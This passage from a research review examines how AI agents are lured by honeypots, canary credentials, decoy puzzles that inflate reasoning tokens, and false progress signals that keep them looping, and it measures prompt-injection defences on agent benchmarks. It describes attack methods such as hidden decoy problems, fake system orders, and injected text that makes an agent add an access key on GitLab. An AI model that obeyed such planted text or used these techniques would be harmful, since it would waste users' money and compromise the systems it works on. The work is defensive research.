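Prediction 2 was that agents pushed to explore more are captured more. The effect depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Claude's rate stayed at 0% with an instruction to list every file, but rose to 14% with an instruction to explore every corner, about 20% with one to check hidden files, and 39% with a mention of hidden clues. If prompts worked like a larger bonus weight η, which applies to everything unfamiliar, the instruction to list every file should have had some effect. Prompts seem to change what the agent looks for more than how much it values the unfamiliar in general.

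Even the highest of these rates doesn't establish capture, because Mouzouni did not measure lost work. In the recorded runs, the agent with the capture-the-flag prompt made nine tool calls, the agent with the ordinary prompt made seven, and both wrote the requested function. The first agent spent its two extra calls looking at the hidden file, which could reasonably count as part of its job because the operator had told it to find a flag.

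## Decoy files, credentials and services

An agent told to break into a network has an obvious reason to open a file called passwords.txt. Network defenders rely on this when they plant fake files, logins and servers for intruders to find. Their tests of these decoys are the largest measurements of how strongly bait attracts language models. But the bait usually looks valuable as well as unfamiliar, so a model may take it without any drive to explore.

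### How honeypots and canary credentials work

A honeypot is a fake server or service set up to attract intruders and record what they do. *OllamaDrama* (2026) sorts honeypots by how much of a real system they imitate, from a bare outline of a service to a complete working system.

A canary credential is a fake password or key whose only purpose is to raise an alarm when someone uses it. Suppose a company leaves a fake cloud key in an old backup file. No employee or program needs that key, so if anyone tries it, the security team knows somebody has been reading the backups and can cut off the connection. Honeytoken is the broader term for any planted data that gives an intruder away. Some designs now target language models specifically, such as those in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky.

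In these studies the agent works for the attacker, so its capture is good for the defender. But bait can be an excellent alarm even when it doesn't distract the agent. An agent that tries a fake key, sees it fail and finishes its attack a second later has lost almost nothing, but it has alerted the defender.

### What 21 models marked for attack

The main comparison between models and people comes from the security company Horizon3.ai, whose white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They tested 21 models on 174 text snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web-server responses, which contained harmless lines, real weaknesses and planted traps. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they classed as traps. The study recorded 10,962 decisions, which works out at three per model for each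 snapshot.

The human figures come from 47 people in an earlier study. The white paper calls them red-teamers, professionals who attack systems to test them, but *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes the same group as a mix of professionals and hacking-contest players.

| Type of snapshot | Traps attacked by models | Traps attacked by people |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
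| Web-server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Web responses | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

Every model attacked traps more often than the human average. Rates ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fake passwords and keys, the most obvious bait, worked 83% to 100% of the time.

The models also found more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% against 44% for people. They marked real weaknesses and traps at almost the same rate, whereas people marked real weaknesses slightly more often than traps. The models may simply have marked more of everything that looked exploitable. The white paper doesn't report how often they marked harmless lines, which would help show how much of the gap that tendency explains.

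When traps were present, people were 22% less likely to target a real risk, while the models showed no statistically significant change, even though they took the bait. By this report's definition of capture, people came closer to being captured than the models did.

The test format made it hard for bait to distract a model. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The test had no alarms or time limit, so a model could mark both a trap and a real weakness in the same answer without penalty.

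### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

In *Hacking the Hackers*, models still attacked in 73.4% of the cases where their reasoning expressed suspicion of a trap, and avoided the trap because of that suspicion in only 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, yet they attacked similar shares of the traps (73% and 68%).

A model can have a good reason to attack something it believes is probably a trap. Let p be the chance that a credential is real, V the value of a real one, and C the cost of setting off an alarm. Trying the credential is worthwhile if

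$$pV > (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that passwords.txt is bait, and a real password would be worth 10. Trying the password gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If the penalty for setting off an alarm is C, the expected penalty is 0.8 × C, so the agent should try the password if C is less than 2.5. In a questionnaire, C is about zero, so by this rule any chance that the password is real justifies an attack. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have reasoned this way about a very old software version, which it called "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing".

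This can't be the whole explanation, because the models could also mark a line as a trap. When a model was highly confident that a line was bait, marking it was a better answer than attacking it.

The 73% figure may also overstate the gap between recognising and avoiding traps. The white paper gives four examples of this gap, but only two show a model attacking something it suspected was a trap. One is the answer from Opus 4.7. In the other, a model described passwords.txt as "an obvious honeypot" and attacked it anyway. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified lines 11 and 12 as decoys, then attacked a trap on line 10 that it took for a real server. Opus 4.8 wrote that "nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait" and attacked a trap it had not noticed. If the 73% includes answers like Kimi's, it partly measures how often a model spots one trap and misses another.

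The white paper also reports that recognizing traps did not predict avoiding them (rank correlation 0.08, p = 0.73). These figures are consistent with a comparison across the 21 models, which would mean that models that name traps more often are no better at avoiding them. That comparison would not show whether a given model is more careful when it notices a trap. Noticing may help a little, since the 73.4% rate after suspicion is slightly below the overall 78.5%.

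### Bait in working systems

An agent with tools and a limited number of steps can waste some of those steps on bait. *AgentLSD* (2026) gave agents security challenges containing decoy web addresses and honeytokens, then compared runs in which the agent requested a decoy with runs in which it did not.

| Model | Runs that took bait | Solved after taking bait | Solved without taking bait |
|---|---|---|---|
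| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek took bait most often but was not harmed by it. GPT-OSS took bait less often, but in the runs where it did, it spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy addresses, compared with about 4 for the other models. If bait caused the whole difference in success, it lowered GPT-OSS's overall rate by about 17 percentage points and Gemma's by about 9.

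Some of that difference probably has another cause. An agent that is making no progress on the real challenge has more time and more reason to try other addresses, so failure may lead agents to the bait as well as result from it. Randomly assigning decoys to some runs and comparing all of those runs with the rest would avoid this problem.

Gemma and DeepSeek wrote much more reasoning than usual when they first touched a decoy, and a manual check suggested that they often recognised the deception. Here, unlike in the questionnaire, the models seem more likely to get away from the trap when they recognise it. They still touched the decoy first, so a defender's alarm would have gone off whether or not they recognised it.

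An agent can also leave with false information. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planted fake secrets and decoy pages around vulnerable web applications. Once a visitor behaved like an attacker, a router sent its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. They tested this on ARTEX, an attack program that real intruders have used, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 30 of 120 tasks, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine. In 10 of those, its exploit worked on the copy, but it did not notice that it had been redirected. In the other 20, it had only found a lure. Five reports called one item a decoy while presenting another fake as real, much as Kimi did.

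On one set of applications, the defence reduced real break-ins by ARTEX from 20 of 40 tasks to none. This result does not measure how attractive the bait was, because ordinary attack traffic could also trigger the switch to the copy.

### Decoys beside the route and on it

An agent may ignore bait if it already has what it needs. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a mock records service with a real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working key. The decoys were away from that page and included a fake internal service and a backup file with a canary key. In one version, the fake service kept producing more pages. The agent, a 9.7-billion-parameter model, read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

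It did this in two sessions, one with each version of the decoys, but the sessions amount to little more than one observation. Both used the same random seed and exactly 8,030 tokens. Since the agent never opened a decoy, it may well have gone through the same steps twice.

Ghifiardi then changed what the debugging page returned and ran 20 sessions of each version with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

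| Debugging page | Sessions that exported real records | Sessions that used the canary key |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | none planted |
| Does not exist | 0 of 20 | none planted |
| Reveals a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The canary raised an alarm in all but one session, but only removing the real key protected the records. In the session without an alarm, the agent tried a key the service did not recognise, then kept requesting a nonexistent page until it ran out of turns.

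The result of 19 out of 20 is weak evidence about exploration. The instructions specified which addresses to look at and where to export the records, so using the key from the debugging page was just the next step. Ghifiardi concludes that traps must be on the attacker's path. This is plausible, but the two studies used different models and tasks as well as different bait locations.

Canaries are useful because a legitimate user has no reason to touch them. In a later test, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key in its prompt. The agent still opened the debugging page, used the canary key it found there instead, and lost the access it needed to do its job. This was capture in the full sense, and it happened once, again with the 4-billion-parameter model. A legitimate agent running on the 9.7-billion-parameter model saw the same kind of bait and left it alone. Ghifiardi recommends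 responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in these tests.

### Does it help to warn the agent?

In a large experiment on people, telling intruders about bait made it more effective. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the Tularosa study, in which professional red-teamers spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real computers. Some of the networks also had 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but resisted every attack. Some participants read an extra sentence saying "There may be deception on the network."

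Among the 60 people whose networks had decoys, those who had read the warning attacked an average of 3.42 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who hadn't. They also touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes rather than 21. One participant admitted to wasting a lot of time looking for the deception. On one common exploit, the group with both decoys and a warning made the fewest attempts against real machines, an average of 0.87 compared with 3.87 for people with neither.

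Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning was vague enough to make people hunt for the deception. In an earlier pilot, where the warning mentioned decoys, people slowed down at first. Hunting for traps may have been part of the task rather than a sign of curiosity. The instructions asked participants to gather as much relevant information about the network as they could, and the warning gave them something else to find out, much as goal reframing does for a language model.

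The company Tracebit repeated the experiment with language models. According to *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), it ran ten models 951 times in a cloud environment that contained weaknesses and canaries. When agents gained administrator rights, they took 14 minutes on average, and in 95.9% of those runs a canary had already raised an alarm. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that agents warned of possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. A summary of the study in *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* (Art, 2026) notes that these agents still set off the canaries.

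Tracebit sells canaries and describes AI agents that carry out attacks as "an existential threat" to a company like it, so it benefits from the finding that canaries still catch such agents after they have been warned. It has less of an obvious reason to exaggerate the warning's effect on break-ins because, as Cox points out, defenders don't write the prompts that attackers give their agents.

hrbrmstr sees a conflict between this study and *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which models that had noticed a trap mostly attacked anyway. But the two studies measured different things. Tracebit's warned agents also kept touching bait. What fell was how often they completed an attack, which a questionnaire can't measure. *Honeyquest for LLMs* also asked every model to look for traps, so it had no unwarned group to compare with.

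Both results would make sense if a warning made agents suspicious of the wrong things. An agent that expects deception might still try a fake key, because trying it is quick, yet give up on a real weakness that looks too easy. A later experiment, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), gives some support for this. Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. With four of the models, runs that achieved at least one of the attack's objectives fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Agents can evidently avoid something they believe is a trap. This result may differ from the questionnaire's because a document told the agents exactly what to avoid, in which case trust in the text matters more than the agent's own suspicion.

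Attackers can also prepare their agents for deception, and Cordeiro and colleagues found that a prepared agent recognises far more honeypots.

### Novelty or value?

Tracebit attributes the success of its traps to curiosity, since an attacking agent has to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads. But an agent can follow promising leads without any drive to explore. A password is useful if it opens something, however many similar files the agent has seen, and the rule for when to try a doubtful credential doesn't depend on how new the credential looks.

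None of these studies compared strange useless items with ordinary useless ones, so they can't settle whether novelty alone attracts an agent (Prediction 1). Their limited evidence suggests that agents are drawn to value instead. The best bait in the questionnaire was fake passwords and keys, the most familiar targets for an intruder. Ghifiardi's decoys were new to the agent, and it ignored them all once it had the real key. In the later tests, some agents went back to the canary key minutes after it had caused them to lose access. Agents seeking novelty should have chosen something they had not tried, so this looks more like persistence with a goal, or a failure to understand why the key no longer worked.

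Prediction 4 is that bait distracts an agent less when it knows an open route to its goal. Ghifiardi's agent with the real key behaved as predicted, but the legitimate agent that swapped its working key for a canary did not. Each is a single case with a small model. Tracebit's agents set off canaries in almost every successful attack even though real weaknesses were available. However, they had to discover those weaknesses first, so they did not start with a known route. GPT-OSS's lower success after taking bait would also fit the prediction if the model turned to decoys because it was stuck.

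A proper test of Prediction 4 requires bait that plainly could not help with the task, and none of these studies used any. Such a test could give a model the same task with and without the real key, adding an unexplained folder of weather records both times. If agents opened that folder more often when the key was missing, being stuck would have made them more distractible as well as more willing to try passwords.

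## Decoy problems and false signs of progress

An attacker can hide a pointless problem in something an agent reads, or make the agent believe that it still has work to do. This bait can harm the user even when the agent finishes its task correctly, because the wasted computation costs money.

### A puzzle hidden in a web page

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, made up of reasoning tokens, before it answers. Providers charge for these tokens but often hide them from users, so an attacker can increase their number without anyone noticing. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put a decoy problem in material the model retrieves. They add an instruction to solve it and to let the result change the answer trivially, for example by one extra word. The model spends reasoning tokens on the decoy and then answers the user's question.

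Their usual decoy was a small reinforcement-learning exercise in which the model had to calculate how much each of a few states was worth. They tested it on SQuAD (questions about short passages), FreshQA (factual questions with Wikipedia pages to consult) and MuSR (reasoning problems based on long stories). These are the results for OpenAI's o1 in the 2026 revision of the paper:

| Test | Reasoning tokens, no decoy | Reasoning tokens, decoy | Increase | Correct, no decoy | Correct, decoy |
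|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% | 100% |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% | 95% |
| MuSR, finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% | 30% |
| MuSR, assigning teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% | 64% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% | 72% |

The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every test. The increase reached 46-fold on SQuAD because o1 normally does little reasoning there.

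Under attack, eight other models used 13 to 39 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD as they normally did. Their accuracy usually changed by only a few points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries. Newer models did not resist the attack better. On FreshQA, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both normally used 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180.

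### Why Sudoku costs more than olympiad problems

To choose a decoy, Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 spent on different kinds of problem.

| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Reinforcement-learning exercise | 14,932 |
| ARC (abstract visual patterns) | 11,200 |
| 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8,923 |
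| SimpleBench (short reasoning questions) | 2,030 |

The difficulty of a problem for humans is a poor guide to how long a model will reason about it. Most people would find an olympiad problem far harder than a Sudoku, yet the Sudoku can keep a model reasoning for longer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check. A wrong digit in a Sudoku eventually causes a visible contradiction, and the model goes back and tries another. In an olympiad proof, the model may not be able to tell whether a step was right, so it has less reason to go back.

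This is a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that a Sudoku has many cells to fill. The gap also varies between models. DeepSeek-R1 spent 17,092 tokens on Sudoku and 12,595 on the olympiad problems, while o1 spent 20,588 and 6,259.

An attacker must also explore to find the decoy that makes a model use the most tokens. Kumar and colleagues treat this search as a bandit problem, with each decoy as an arm and the logarithm of the token count as the reward. On FreshQA, GPT-5 used 11,900 tokens with a decoy found by their search, compared with 3,600 with a hand-written one.

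### Coding agents

Kumar and colleagues also hid decoys in material that coding agents read while writing small programs, such as a blackjack game. The decoys were in README files, existing code, and skills, which are instruction files for a particular kind of job. The decoy's solution determined some minor feature of the program, such as a colour.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, no decoy | Decoy in README | Decoy in code | Decoy in skill |
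|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |

The largest increase was 12.7-fold, and every program still passed its tests. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three, but reasoning tokens are only part of the extra work, because some agents also wrote programs to solve the decoy. With a poisoned skill, Claude Code's output grew 4.2-fold and Codex's 3.7-fold.

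An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, so the results for skills say little about whether puzzles attract it.

### Does the decoy work without an instruction?

Kumar and colleagues' text decoys all came with an instruction to solve them, but this was often not enough. Models tended to ignore the instruction when it gave no clear reason for solving the problem privately. The successful versions made the decoy look necessary for answering the user. Puzzles therefore don't seem to attract models the way a noisy screen attracts an agent with an exploration bonus. If they did, a model would work on a puzzle without being told to.

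In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the instruction from that of the puzzle. They compared hostile instructions with and without a puzzle, in attacks meant to spoil the model's answers. On general-knowledge questions, the instruction alone was enough to divert DeepSeek-R1, and both kinds of attack cut its accuracy from 89% to under 1%. Adding a competition maths problem raised its token use from about 540 to about 4,900. They did not test a puzzle without an instruction.

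The closest test of that comes from robotics. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) placed text in road scenes and asked vision-language models for a one-sentence driving decision. They measured how many times longer the models took with the text than without it.

| Text in the scene | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.97× | 1.04× | 1.01× |
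| Generic request to reason | 1.32× | 1.36× | 3.52× |
| Kumar and colleagues' decoys | 0.95–1.05× | 1.02–1.12× | 2.42–3.84× |
| Text optimised for this attack | 4.54× | 3.52× | 16.75× |

The random text was out of place in a road scene but did not slow the model down, which counts against the idea that novelty alone holds a model's attention. The optimised text combined a moral conflict with explicit requests to reason and write an algorithm, so the result doesn't show what would happen without those requests.

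In one of Han and colleagues' intermediate results, a plain statement about a car's acceleration, with no question or request, made the response 4.25 times as long. However, this sentence came from the most effective tenth of 1,500 candidates, and the model may have processed it as a description of the traffic.

Irrelevant text can also disrupt reasoning in ordinary questions. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) reports that adding cat trivia to a maths problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, and that additions of this kind doubled the response length at least 16% of the time. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes models that considered a simple answer and then went back to irrelevant details. Reasoning doesn't seem to protect against this. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested 38 models on economics questions, models that reason by default lost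 as much accuracy to an irrelevant passage as models that cannot reason.

In all three studies, the irrelevant material was part of the question, where it is reasonable to treat every sentence as relevant. The same is true of Kumar and colleagues' image test. They added facts, foreign-language text or an unusual art style to pictures of everyday objects and asked what the user should know about the object. The additions mostly contained no instructions. Reasoning tokens rose only 1.5- to 2.7-fold, and the added facts were arguably relevant to such an open question.

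Irrelevant material can have some effect without an instruction, but the largest increases depended on an instruction. The evidence that puzzles alone attract models is weak.

### Tests of defences

Kumar and colleagues tried several defences on MuSR problems. Three programs meant to catch hostile prompts (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) flagged none of the decoys. The researchers also had a model either remove irrelevant text from the retrieved material or paraphrase all of it. They used general decoys, which fit any page, and tailored ones, which make an important fact in the page seem to depend on the decoy's solution.

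| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

When the model filtered pages with general decoys, the final answers were entirely about the decoy. Presumably the filter kept the puzzle, which claimed to be essential, and threw away the story. With tailored decoys, filtering removed the extra reasoning but also seems to have removed facts the model needed. (The paper's text gives the accuracy in this case as 40%, not 30%.)

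Kumar and colleagues call the defences largely ineffective, but that seems too harsh on paraphrasing, which removed all of the extra reasoning for general decoys and most of it for tailored ones. It is hard to say how much paraphrasing reduced accuracy, because the test probably used very few questions. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 10%, and the undefended model did much better with a decoy than without one.

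### Convincing an agent that it has not finished

An agent that works in a loop has to decide when to stop. Some agents prompt the model to check whether the task is complete, and others stop when the model writes a final answer or makes no more tool calls. Either way, the decision is based on text, some of which an attacker may have written.

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on this decision with 10 kinds of false signal. Three misreported progress by moving the target, adding endless phases or claiming the work was nearly done. The others used fake system orders, appeals to effort already spent or to what experts do, endless checks, circular prerequisites, praise and invented scores. The agents used eight models and worked on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, such as browsing the web and reading files.

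With fixed prompts, agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps as normal. In the detailed results, the averages for individual models range from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini, though the paper's text names other models as the most and least vulnerable. A few attacks backfired. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking stopped slightly sooner than normal when told to perform endless checks.

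The attacks had less effect on tasks with checkable answers. Fake system orders multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics. Xu and colleagues argue that this is because an agent can verify a calculation but has no clear way to tell when open-ended research is complete.

They then built a program that adapts the attack to its target. It runs eight short trials to find which kinds of signal an agent is sensitive to, then writes prompts for the agent's task. The average rose to 3.57 times the normal number of steps, and the maximum was 25 times. In the cases they examined closely, agents dismissed generic prompts as irrelevant but followed ones that mentioned people or places from the task. This fits earlier experiments, in which web agents clicked more often on text that mentioned their task.

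The attack program behind the 3.57-fold average had up to 20 rounds of three attempts against each agent and task, and it revised failed prompts after reading the agent's reasoning and actions. Someone who only publishes a web page can't see those and would have to practise on a similar agent.

The program chose among the 10 signals partly by using a version of the UCB rule. With exploration switched off, the program settled too early on one kind of signal and succeeded about 6 percentage points less often.

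In these experiments, a program simulated the tools by making up plausible results, which kept broken pages and other accidents out of the comparison. But a simulated search can always return something new, while a real one eventually runs out of results or repeats them, so agents with real tools might stop sooner. Xu and colleagues also did not score the answers. Some of the extra steps may have been useful checking, and others may have made the agent miss a correct answer.

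### Tools that create more work

An attacker who controls a tool can make unnecessary steps a real requirement. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes a malicious skill that makes an agent complete a long series of "calibration" steps before it can get its result. Each step does bring the agent closer to its result, but the procedure has no purpose. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a similar attack that edits only the text of a tool, so that the agent makes a long chain of calls and still completes its task.

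Such tools can be hard to recognise because useful ones also request corrections. *OverServe* (2026) uses a model to review tool code, and the model's instructions describe it as normal for a tool to suggest using other tools to fix a problem and then checking again.

Agents also get stuck without an attacker. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential endless loops, many caused by unlimited retries. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents given harmless requests readily started background processes with no stopping condition.

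*DeLoop* (2026) studied agents that repeat actions without learning anything new. Working from a shortened record of its earlier steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs with such loops and 12% of those without. The loops use up steps, but difficult tasks may cause both the loops and the failures. An unusually long run is therefore poor evidence that someone planted bait.

### How far the comparison with exploration bonuses goes

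A prediction-error bonus and a hidden decoy both make an agent spend effort on something worthless. But random text, which had no effect on the models in the road scenes, would produce a large bonus.

A learning-progress bonus, which gives no reward for noise, is a closer match for reasoning models. If Kumar and colleagues are right about Sudoku, these models keep going while they can check their steps and give up sooner when they can't. A Sudoku would then resemble the learnable but worthless rooms that could trap an agent with this bonus.

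However, the agents continue for different reasons. A language model receives no bonus at run time. It solves the decoy because the text presents it as part of the job, then returns to the user's question. An agent that received an endless bonus for the decoy would never leave it.

Rewards during training could have left models with a habit that works like a bonus. Zhang and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They concluded that this training makes models easier to distract, but the figures in their table suggest the opposite. With an arithmetic distractor, the trained model got 9.7% of general-knowledge questions right and the untrained one 0.7%. Either the columns are mislabeled or the conclusion is wrong, so the comparison doesn't show whether training leaves such a habit.

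False progress also differs from learning progress in what an attacker has to provide. To exploit a learning-progress bonus, an attacker needs something the agent can really learn. But a language model can read about its progress, so an attacker can write a false report of it.

A simple model of stopping shows the difference. Suppose finishing the task is worth V and each step costs c. After n steps without success, the agent thinks the next step will finish the task with probability $q_n$. It continues as long as

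$$q_n V > c$$

An agent that learns from its own record might estimate its chance of success on the next step as $q_n = 1/(n+2)$ after $n$ failures. This estimate starts at one half and falls with each failure, so if the penalty for each step is a tenth of V, the agent stops after eight failures. But if the agent receives a message after every step that the work is almost done, and believes it enough to keep $q_n$ at one half, it never stops.

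Real agents seem to fall in between, since the average attack in LoopTrap slightly more than doubled the number of steps. When a task has a checkable answer, the agent's estimate depends more on evidence and less on what the text claims.

### Did false progress trap the agents?

Prediction 3 was that false or endless progress traps agents that judge by progress. Xu and colleagues' results support a weaker version, because the false signals usually delayed agents rather than trapping them. The longest runs may be exceptions, though a step limit could also have ended some of them.

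It is less clear that false signs of progress kept the agents going. The three signals that misreported progress multiplied the number of steps by 2.35 on average, and the other seven by 2.34. Praise and invented scores also suggest progress, but counting them as progress signals only changes the averages to 2.40 and 2.29. A fake order to keep checking worked about as well as a false report that the work was nearly complete.

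Many of the progress reports also included an instruction to continue, so obedience could explain part of their effect. Comparing the same task with and without signs of progress would settle this only if none of the messages included that instruction.

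## Defences and their cost in task performance

A defence can limit what an agent sees, how strongly hostile content attracts it, what it may do next, or how much harm results. Any of these limits can also stop the agent from doing its job, and performance suffers even when nobody attacks, as it did for the bandit algorithms that tolerate corrupted rewards. A designer therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its tasks, both with and without the defence.

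### When is an unexpected file worth opening?

Suppose that investigating an unexpected file is worth 0.2 of a task on average, because such files sometimes contain what the agent needs. But 2% of them are hostile, and a hostile file does damage worth 20 tasks. With v for the value of looking, p for the share of hostile files and L for the damage, an agent that opens every unexpected file gets an average of

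$$v - pL = 0.2 - 0.02\times 20 = -0.2$$

An agent that opens half of these files at random loses 0.1 per file it comes across, while one that opens none loses nothing. Making the agent less curious reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it can never make exploring worthwhile.

Suppose a permission check lets the agent open anything but blocks the most damaging actions, so that a hostile file makes it lose only 2 tasks. Opening every file then gains an average of 0.2 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.16 tasks per file, and the agent explores as much as before. Opening files is worthwhile as long as p, the share of files that are hostile, is below v/L, where v is the gain from opening a file and L is the loss from a hostile one. The check raises that limit from 1% to 10%.

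A filter changes both the gain and the loss from opening files. If it removes 90% of hostile files but also 30% of the useful content, the gain falls from 0.2 to 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so opening the remaining files has a net gain of 0.10.

The permission check may also cause the agent to fail more tasks. If each task includes one unexpected file, a check that causes 16 more failures per 100 tasks cancels the whole gain.

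### Filters and allowlists

Two benchmarks supply many of the available measurements. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 tasks, such as paying bills and managing email, and 629 attack cases. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 longer tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Both use indirect prompt injection, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. Neither benchmark tests bait that contains no instruction.

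Li and colleagues tested ten defences on AgentDyn. These are the results for nine of them with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Mark untrusted text (spotlighting) | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (filter) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
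| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Tool Filter (removes tools that seem irrelevant at the start) | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent (updates tool permissions during the task) | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT (plans first, then checks departures from the plan) | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL (fixes the whole plan in advance) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three filters are small models that check each tool output for injected instructions. AgentDyn is hard for them because it also includes helpful instructions, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. PIGuard and ProtectAI could not distinguish these from attacks, so the agent could complete almost no tasks. Prompt Guard 2 let the helpful instructions through, but when it detected an attack it discarded the entire output, including information the agent needed. An attacker could therefore put an obvious injection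 on a page to make the filter discard the page's contents. *ActGuard* (2026) also reports that filters either miss attacks or remove too much.

An allowlist permits requests only to certain sites, whatever the wording of a page. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested one on an agent they had told to obey any instruction on the screen. All 21 attempts to send requests to unauthorised sites succeeded without the allowlist and none succeeded with it. Every corresponding legitimate operation still worked with the allowlist in place.

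The list did not stop attacks that stayed on a permitted site. In another test, all 14 of these attacks succeeded. In one, the user wanted a comment posted on the code-hosting site GitLab, and the injected text made the agent add an access key to a project there. A list of permitted operations on each site blocked these attacks, but somebody has to write and update that list.

It is also hard to judge from these tests how much an allowlist reduces task performance, because the legitimate tasks needed only permitted sites. An agent looking for the cause of an obscure error, for example, may need a site that nobody thought to list.

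### Training models to ignore instructions

Developers can also leave the hostile text in place and make the model less likely to follow it. The simplest methods do this through the prompt. One of them, spotlighting, lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 38% to 28% with no visible loss of competence, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 12% to 4%.

Developers can go further and train the model, showing it retrieved text that contains an instruction and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's request. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, completed 55% of AgentDyn tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. The ordinary Llama model completed only 10% of tasks, and 12% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider Meta SecAlign the most practical of the defences they tested. But security training is unlikely to explain a more than fivefold difference in task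 completion. The ordinary model may have failed for some other reason, such as trouble with the format of tool calls, in which case the comparison is little help in judging the training's effect on task performance.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) compares versions of a smaller Llama model on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Training on example answers reduced successful attacks from 4.2% to 0.9%, while tasks completed under attack rose from 25% to 32%. A second stage, which trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones, reduced successful attacks to zero, but tasks completed fell to 28%. The margins of error for the completion rates overlap, so there is no clear evidence that training reduced task completion.

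Combining defences may achieve less than their separate results suggest. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training GPT-5 Mini to rank instructions by the authority of their source, which made it better at resisting injections. Most of the added safeguards that had helped the original model helped the trained model less, and some made it easier to attack.

All these attack rates come from fixed attacks, but a determined attacker would adapt. Adaptive attackers bypassed 12 defences in one study and all eight in another, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defence, and found that Meta SecAlign gave essentially no protection. In most attempts, the attacker succeeded by imitating messages from the system.

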